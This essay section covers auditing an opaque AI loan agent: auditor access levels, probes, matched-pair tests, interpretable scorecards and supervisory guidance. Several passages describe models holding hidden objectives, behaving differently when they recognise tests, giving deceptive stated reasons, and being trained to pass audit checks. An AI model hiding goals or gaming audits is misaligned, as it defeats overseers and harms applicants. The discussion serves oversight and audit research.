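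*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes a related test for whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If nobody can train a classifier to tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the chatbot is unlikely to treat the two groups differently. An auditor could run the same test on the loan agent, using ethnicity instead of politics. But a large language model's activations will often contain enough information for the classifier to succeed, and success would show only that the information is there, not that it affected the rating.

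Some proxies are hard to judge even when the auditor knows what the model uses. Selbst and Barocas discuss an imagined hiring model that selects people by their taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and membership in a legally protected group. Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is really using group membership unless the employer shows otherwise. Selbst and Barocas object that musical taste might reflect a legitimate trait that nobody has measured. The presumption still seems sensible for a regulator, because the employer is better placed than the applicant to investigate.

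The reason a lender gives for a decision may not be the one that produced it. If the lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment, a regulator can compare her with other customers who missed a payment and rerun her file without it. These tests usually show whether the missed payment caused the refusal. They may fail if the missed payment and her postcode are each enough for a refusal, because the model would still refuse her with the missed payment removed. The regulator then has to remove both, and may need to look inside the model to learn that the postcode was also enough.

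The lender or its provider may claim that the model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it picked up in training and that ordinary tests do not reveal. For example, a model might favour people who work for the provider's business customers, except in files that look like tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides such an objective during testing produces the same test outputs as a model that never had it, so more tests of the same kind can't tell the two apart.

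### How much access does an auditor need?

Casper and colleagues distinguish the following levels of access. The uses in the last column apply them to the loan agent.

| Access | What the auditor can do or see | Use in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Choose inputs and look at outputs | Remove the missed payment and count refusals |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | See some internal information, such as token probabilities | See how likely "40" was as well as "60", without hundreds of runs of the last step |
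| Full access (white-box) | See weights and activations, and train the model further | Trace the rating to features and suppress them |
| Background information (outside-the-box) | Read code, documentation, training data and the developer's test results | Learn whether the provider ever tested for bias by postcode |

An auditor with full access to a model may still lack the background information, and the reverse is also common. If the lender uses a hosted model, its own auditor often has only the first level of access.

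Casper and colleagues argue that query-only audits are too weak for rigorous scrutiny. Auditors can't try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones they think of. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in how it reaches its answers. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw.

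*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs, at minimum, queries to the system. Queries give the auditor concrete evidence about the actual system, and the paper holds that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee is too strong if a model can distinguish a test from real use, as Seth and Sankarapu report that some can. The risk is smaller when the auditor reruns a real loan file with its original documents, because little distinguishes the rerun from ordinary use.

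The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also discusses when auditors need stronger access. An auditor can answer most questions about the refused loan by querying the model and reading a good decision record. Full access becomes worthwhile when the auditor suspects something that queries can't confirm or rule out, such as the model inferring ethnicity from a combination of many clues.

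Providers worry that auditors will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the provider's computers, so that they can study the weights but not copy them. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model. They could also work at the provider's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. These arrangements address much of the concern about trade secrets, but designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem.

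### What do the rules presume auditors can check?

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that AI rules presume and the access that independent evaluators usually get. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, seven of them in detail, including California's SB-53 and the AI Act's Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. For each, they asked what an auditor would have to see to verify the claims the framework relies on, and whether organisations such as METR routinely get to see it.

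The available access did not match all the claims in any of the seven. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, came closest because it breaks its requirements into specific tests that an outsider can mostly run with queries. California's SB-53 did worst because it calls for evidence on catastrophic risks but omits the outside safety checks that an earlier bill would have required.

The comparison involves a good deal of judgment, because none of these frameworks states a required level of access in the paper's terms. The paper infers the level for each one, and checks only four of the 21 against the original legal text. Most of the frameworks also deal with the safety of AI models in general, so the gap is weak evidence about whether a supervisor can check a refused loan.

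Their distinction between kinds of claim is more useful to the lender. They consider outside tests enough to establish limits on a model's bias and to show that it has a certain ability, but not to show that it has no hidden objective. Whether this conflicts with the warning from Casper and colleagues about statistical tests depends on what the lender claims. A regulator should ask for claims that an auditor can measure, such as "Refusal rates for similar applicants differ by less than 2 percentage points between ethnic groups." It should be suspicious of "The model never uses ethnicity", because that claim covers everything the model might do and no number of test files can prove it.

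Where rules do demand proof that something is absent, Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial with three kinds of internal evidence:

1. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations.
2. An experiment that changes parts of the model to see which ones affect the behaviour.
3. A comparison of the model before and after its safety training.

An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, repeat the tests on a secure computer and publish the result, pass or fail. The authors think the first two are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, at least on a small scale. They also take seriously the objection that a probe can give the same result every time and still misidentify the mechanism. Mahale's experiments support that concern, since different defensible settings led to contradictory circuits in the same small model. Agreement between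 three different methods would be more convincing than a result from any one of them, but a developer could train a model to pass all three.

### From an audit of the system to one decision

In 2025 Marks and colleagues reported an exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team that had no access to the data. This is good evidence that wider access helps, but weaker evidence for the interpretability tools themselves, because the less successful team also lacked the data. The exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect, since the model did have a hidden objective to find.

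Even a clear finding about the model does not show whether it affected a particular applicant. Suppose an audit shows that the model favours people who work for the provider's business customers. To find out whether this affected her, the auditor can put one of those companies in her file as her employer, adjust the letter and bank statements to match, and run it 400 times. If the agent still refuses about 360 times, the hidden aim is real but made no measurable difference to her. If refusals fall to 200, she has a strong complaint, because the agent would have refused her less often with the same finances and a different employer. The missed payment would still be a true reason for her refusal, but the lender would have omitted a second reason, her employer.

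An audit that finds no hidden objective in the model doesn't show that the decision to refuse her was correct either, because the model will still refuse her if the agent has fetched a record of another customer's missed payment.

The accuracy of a test across many cases can also give a false impression of what it shows about one. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive answers in experiments, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Suppose a lender uses such a probe on 100,000 decisions, and the model's stated reasons are deceptive in 100 of them. At the lower figure, the probe catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 999 decisions. The chance that a flagged decision really involves deception is then:

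95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent

Even if the probe flags the applicant's refusal, the odds are about ten to one that the stated reasons were honest. The flag would justify rerunning her file, but the lender could not treat it as proof that the reasons were dishonest.

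## Should a readable model decide instead?

Auditors need reruns and probes because the lender chose a model that nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin urges organisations to use models whose workings people can follow whenever a decision deeply affects someone's life.

### Rudin's argument

Many explanations of opaque models come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, the firm could use it and discard the original. If it matches the original 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. This is a strong objection to LIME and similar methods, but not to rerunning the agent itself with one fact changed.

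Rudin also worries about facts outside a model's data. COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending, does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for that themselves, and she thinks many may not know this. A scorecard would make the omission obvious. If a loan officer learned that a failure at the bank had caused the first applicant's missed payment, the officer could subtract the 15 points for it on the invented scorecard, lowering the score from 60 to 45, which the lender accepts. The officer could not adjust the loan agent's rating this way.

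Simple models also reduce the risk of typing errors because they need fewer entries. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff get 1 per cent of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. With three entries, it is about 3 per cent.

Rudin doubts that firms gain much accuracy by using models they cannot interpret, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. The team improved its predictions much more by reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting them. She also argues from theory that many different models often fit a limited set of data about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

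She therefore proposes a rule for certain high-stakes decisions: no organisation may use an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, places the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that opaque models would then rarely qualify. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models were at the same task. That seems hard to object to, since the lender would have to run one more test and the auditor would learn whether the opaque model was more accurate.

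### Points and curves

One of Rudin's examples is a scorecard that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Software chose the facts and the points from past cases:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| An earlier arrest for a local ordinance offence | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

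A 23-year-old with three earlier arrests, none of them for a local offence, gets 2 points, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 per cent. At 25 the same person would get 1 point and a risk of 50.0 per cent. To find the points, the software looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that make this sum as small as possible:

average prediction error + *λ* × number of facts that get points

The number *λ* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to drop one fact.

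A scorecard changes abruptly at its cut-offs, such as the 25th birthday. An additive model avoids this by using a curve for each input factor:

score = starting value + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(time in job) + *f*₃(missed payments)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

An invented model scores the second applicant by starting at −2.6 and adding 0.3 for her low income, 0.6 for her four months in a new job and 0.9 for her missed payment. Her score is −0.8, which gives a 31 per cent chance of default. With a clean payment record, the payment curve would give −0.2 instead of 0.9, and the chance would be 13 per cent. The manager can print the curves for income, time in the job and payment record, and mark her position on each.

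The Explainable Boosting Machine, which Microsoft developed, is a widely used additive model. Because it simply adds up contributions, it gives exact explanations of single predictions, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes. Additive models can also include terms for pairs of facts. With one such term, a single line reproduces all eight mean ratings that the agent gave to versions of her file:

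rating = 10 + 10 × A + 5 × B + 20 × C + 15 × B × C

As before, A, B and C stand for her low income, new job and missed payment, and each equals 1 or 0. Anyone can check this formula, but eight versions of one file don't show how well it would work for other applicants.

Additive models are not always readable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the plots for pairs of facts are often so irregular that nobody can compare them with what experts know. A lender would struggle to justify a plot in which risk falls for people with 31 to 33 months in a job and then rises again. Koike therefore allows only simple shapes. On six datasets, the simplified models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, and nearly as accurate as those with pairs.

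### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen tabular datasets, including four about credit. On those four, it scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who defaulted than to a random person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

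| Credit data | Linear model | Additive model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |

The linear model gives each fact a fixed weight. The additive model is the Explainable Boosting Machine. On the first dataset, the best model would put 867 of 1,000 such pairs in the right order and the additive model 865. Few lenders would notice the difference. But the scores come from combining several trained versions of each model, so a single additive model that a manager could read might do slightly worse.

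Point tables lose more accuracy than curves. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) tests a method that produces short tables of points, with about 17 rules on average in yes-or-no tasks. On home equity credit, the method scored 0.776, against 0.801 for XGBoost, a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees. It put 25 more pairs per 1,000 in the wrong order than XGBoost did, so a lender with thousands of loans would have reason to prefer curves.

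Outside credit, the evidence is more mixed. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common ones on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But across all 51 datasets in *TabArena*, the best model for each dataset had an error that was, on average, 14.4 per cent lower than the additive model's and 8.3 per cent lower than that of LightGBM, another tree-based method.

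Opaque models have improved since then. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) tested new models that learn from a huge variety of tables before they receive the lender's own. These models lead the same benchmark, and LightGBM's gap to the best model has roughly doubled, to 16.4 per cent. The results do not include the Explainable Boosting Machine, but its gap has presumably grown too. Rudin's claim that opacity gains little still looks sound for the four credit tables, though a lender should test it again with the newest models and its own loans. The lender should also try several readable models, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no predictions.

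### From the letter to the scorecard

All these comparisons start from a finished table. The loan agent starts from an employer's letter and bank statements, and no scorecard can read those. The lender could divide the work as follows:

1. A language model reads the documents and fills in a short form. Next to each entry it copies the passage it relied on.
2. Software checks that the passage really occurs in the document and that the document belongs to the applicant. A person compares the entries with the documents, at least before every refusal.
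3. The scorecard adds up the points, and the lender compares the total with its limit of 45.

For the first applicant, who asked for 12,000 euros, the completed form might look like this:

| Fact | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | – | 10 |
| Contract ends within six months | Letter: "The contract ends on 30 June" | 19 |
| Missed payment in the past two years | Bank statement: "Direct debit returned unpaid, 12 January" | 15 |
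| Loan of more than four months' income | Bank statement: salary of 2,800 euros a month | 16 |
| Total | | 60 |

Every step after the form can now be explained. The manager can state the reasons without any tests, and the same form always gives the same total. If the letter gave a date in June of the following year, the mistake is visible beside the evidence. Once someone corrects it, the total falls to 41 and the lender approves the loan. When the agent made all the decisions, the same mistake could go unnoticed in its notes.

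The extraction stays opaque, so nobody can say what in the model's computation led it to overlook the year. The copied passages help an auditor find entries that the model invented or misread, but someone has to read the whole letter to find what the model left out, such as a sentence on the second page promising to renew the contract.

An auditor can at least measure how often the extraction fails. Suppose staff check 500 letters by hand and find 10 wrong dates, an error rate of 2 per cent. If 8 of the errors are among 100 letters translated from another language and 2 are among the other 400, the rates are 8 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The scorecard would treat every form alike, but immigrants' forms would be more likely to contain a wrong date.

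The choice of entries matters as much as the checking. The form should contain facts that two careful people would enter the same way, such as dates and amounts. If it asked the language model to rate "stability of employment" from 1 to 10, the model would again be making most of the decision, and the scorecard would only make that decision look orderly.

People who check a usually accurate model may also start approving its entries without looking. The lender can test for this by planting a few errors. It can also ask applicants to check their forms before it decides, since they know when their own contracts end.

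This design discards any fact the form has no field for. The letter might describe a promotion that makes default less likely, and the agent could have considered that. None of the benchmarks measures this loss, so the lender would have to run both systems on past loans and compare their predictions with whether borrowers repaid. The mixed design seems the better choice where officers can list the relevant facts in advance, as they usually can for a small loan. It suits a complicated insurance claim less well, because the form's designers may not have anticipated the decisive fact.

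### Is this stricter than what we ask of people?

Before the lender had an agent, a loan officer read the letters, and nobody could inspect the officer's brain. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own choices. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

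Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior by working out a plausible cause instead of observing the real one, and are right when the two happen to coincide. A loan officer could reject an applicant because of their accent and sincerely believe the reason was a missed payment. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter, similarly argues that judges could probably name some of the information they considered but not say exactly how they weighed it.

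In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many demands for transparency hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. Like Doshi-Velez and colleagues, they thought explanations of automated decisions should generally be the practical kind that people give, which refer to what the person knew and wanted.

One reply is that people can be questioned and held liable. A court can put the loan officer under oath, compare her answers with her emails, and punish her if she lies. The agent can also answer questions, but it has no job or reputation to lose. The lender is still liable for its agent, so the applicant can sue the lender. But Rudin observes that the companies that profit from a model are not necessarily responsible for the quality of each prediction, and a provider may never learn that its model wrongly refused an applicant.

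The other reply is that a model repeats its fault on a larger scale. Suppose an officer handles 500 applications a year and, out of prejudice, wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them. Those 5 people might get a fairer hearing from a colleague. A model with the same fault that handles 50,000 applications wrongly refuses 500 people, and they get the same answer at every branch.

Repetition also makes a model easier to examine. An auditor can give the agent the same file 400 times, changing only the postcode, while an officer would recognize it the second time. If this reveals a fault, the lender can correct it everywhere at once. Scale is therefore a good argument for testing models more thoroughly than people, but a weaker argument for requiring models to be readable.

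The comparison with people still doesn't justify using an opaque model when a readable one would perform as well. We accept opaque reasoning from loan officers because there are no officers whose reasoning we can read, but a lender that could use a scorecard has a readable alternative to the opaque model.

### Judging the results of many decisions

A regulator could let the lender choose the model and check the model's results, for example by comparing error rates between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be labelled higher risk by COMPAS.

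Wrong refusals are harder for a lender to count, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of them and see who repays. If 70 of 100 women in the sample repay but only 50 of 100 men do, the lender may be holding women to a stricter standard.

A difference in error rates does not show what caused it. ProPublica also built a simple model of COMPAS's scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and concluded that COMPAS used race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

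A matched-pair test gets closer to the cause. The auditor prepares two versions of each file that differ only in one respect, such as a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity. In an invented test with 1,000 pairs, the agent approves only the version with the majority name in 60 pairs and only the version with the minority name in 30. It treats the other 910 pairs alike. The minority name lowers the approval rate by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of:

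1.96 × √[60 + 30 − (60 − 30)² ÷ 1,000] ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The auditor has found a discrimination problem at the lender without explaining any single decision. But a refused applicant with a minority name cannot learn from this whether she was refused because of her name. If the agent refused 400 files with minority names, it approved 60 of them, or 15 per cent, under the other name, and her file may or may not be one of the 60. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, since the agent's answers vary from run to run. To find out whether her name mattered, the auditor would have to run her file many times under both names.

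Good overall results help the applicant even less. A lender could have equal error rates for every group and still refuse her because it read another customer's letter.

A readable model also doesn't make these tests unnecessary. A scorecard that never uses ethnicity can still refuse one ethnic group more often if people in that group tend to have short contracts. The auditor can see the 19 points for a short contract, but needs data on many applicants to learn whom those points affect and whether a short contract predicts default equally well in each group.

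### What supervisors advise

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements that supervisors could require inherently explainable models for critical activities, or at least sufficiently informative explanation methods for opaque ones. As a first step, supervisors could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs, which is close to Rudin's weaker proposal.

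They disagree with her when the opaque model is much better. If it falls only slightly short of the standard for explanation and its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", they would let a firm use it under safeguards, including frequent tests of whether its outputs are stable, human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations. The firm might also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if a fault appears. They fear that a ban would keep banks from managing risks better, but expect that firms may have to limit language models to low-risk activities.

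The credit results in *TabArena* give a lender little basis for claiming that an opaque model is significantly better than an additive one. The lender's best argument for the agent would be that it uses the information in the letters, but the lender would have to show that this information improves predictions. The paper gives its authors' own views and does not bind any supervisor.

Some supervisors have gone further. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to treat a model they have bought as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. Taken literally, that would rule out the loan agent. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives insurers the option of using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, which resembles the mixed design.

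The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a firmer position than the paper. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, it advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise a readable model and avoid "black box" systems. It names credit as a field where standards of justification largely dictate fully transparent systems. It classes neural networks as black boxes, and additive models and decision trees as broadly interpretable. The ICO is less strict about biological or physical data, and accepts that opaque models may be the most effective way to recognise speech or classify images.

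The guidance also covers opaque "challenger" models, which some banks and insurers run alongside a readable model for comparison. The British version of our lender could use its agent this way. But if it showed the agent's ratings to the officers who make the decisions, the ICO would expect it to document and explain the agent to the same standard as the main model.

The ICO still publishes this advice, under a notice that all the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force. The notice does not state whether the ICO has revised the advice to fit the Act, so a British lender should check its legal duties against the Act itself. The lender can still easily follow the ICO's recommendation that a firm choosing an opaque model keep a record of how it made that choice. For the loan agent, the record would have to include the readable models the lender tried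 and how much worse they predicted defaults.
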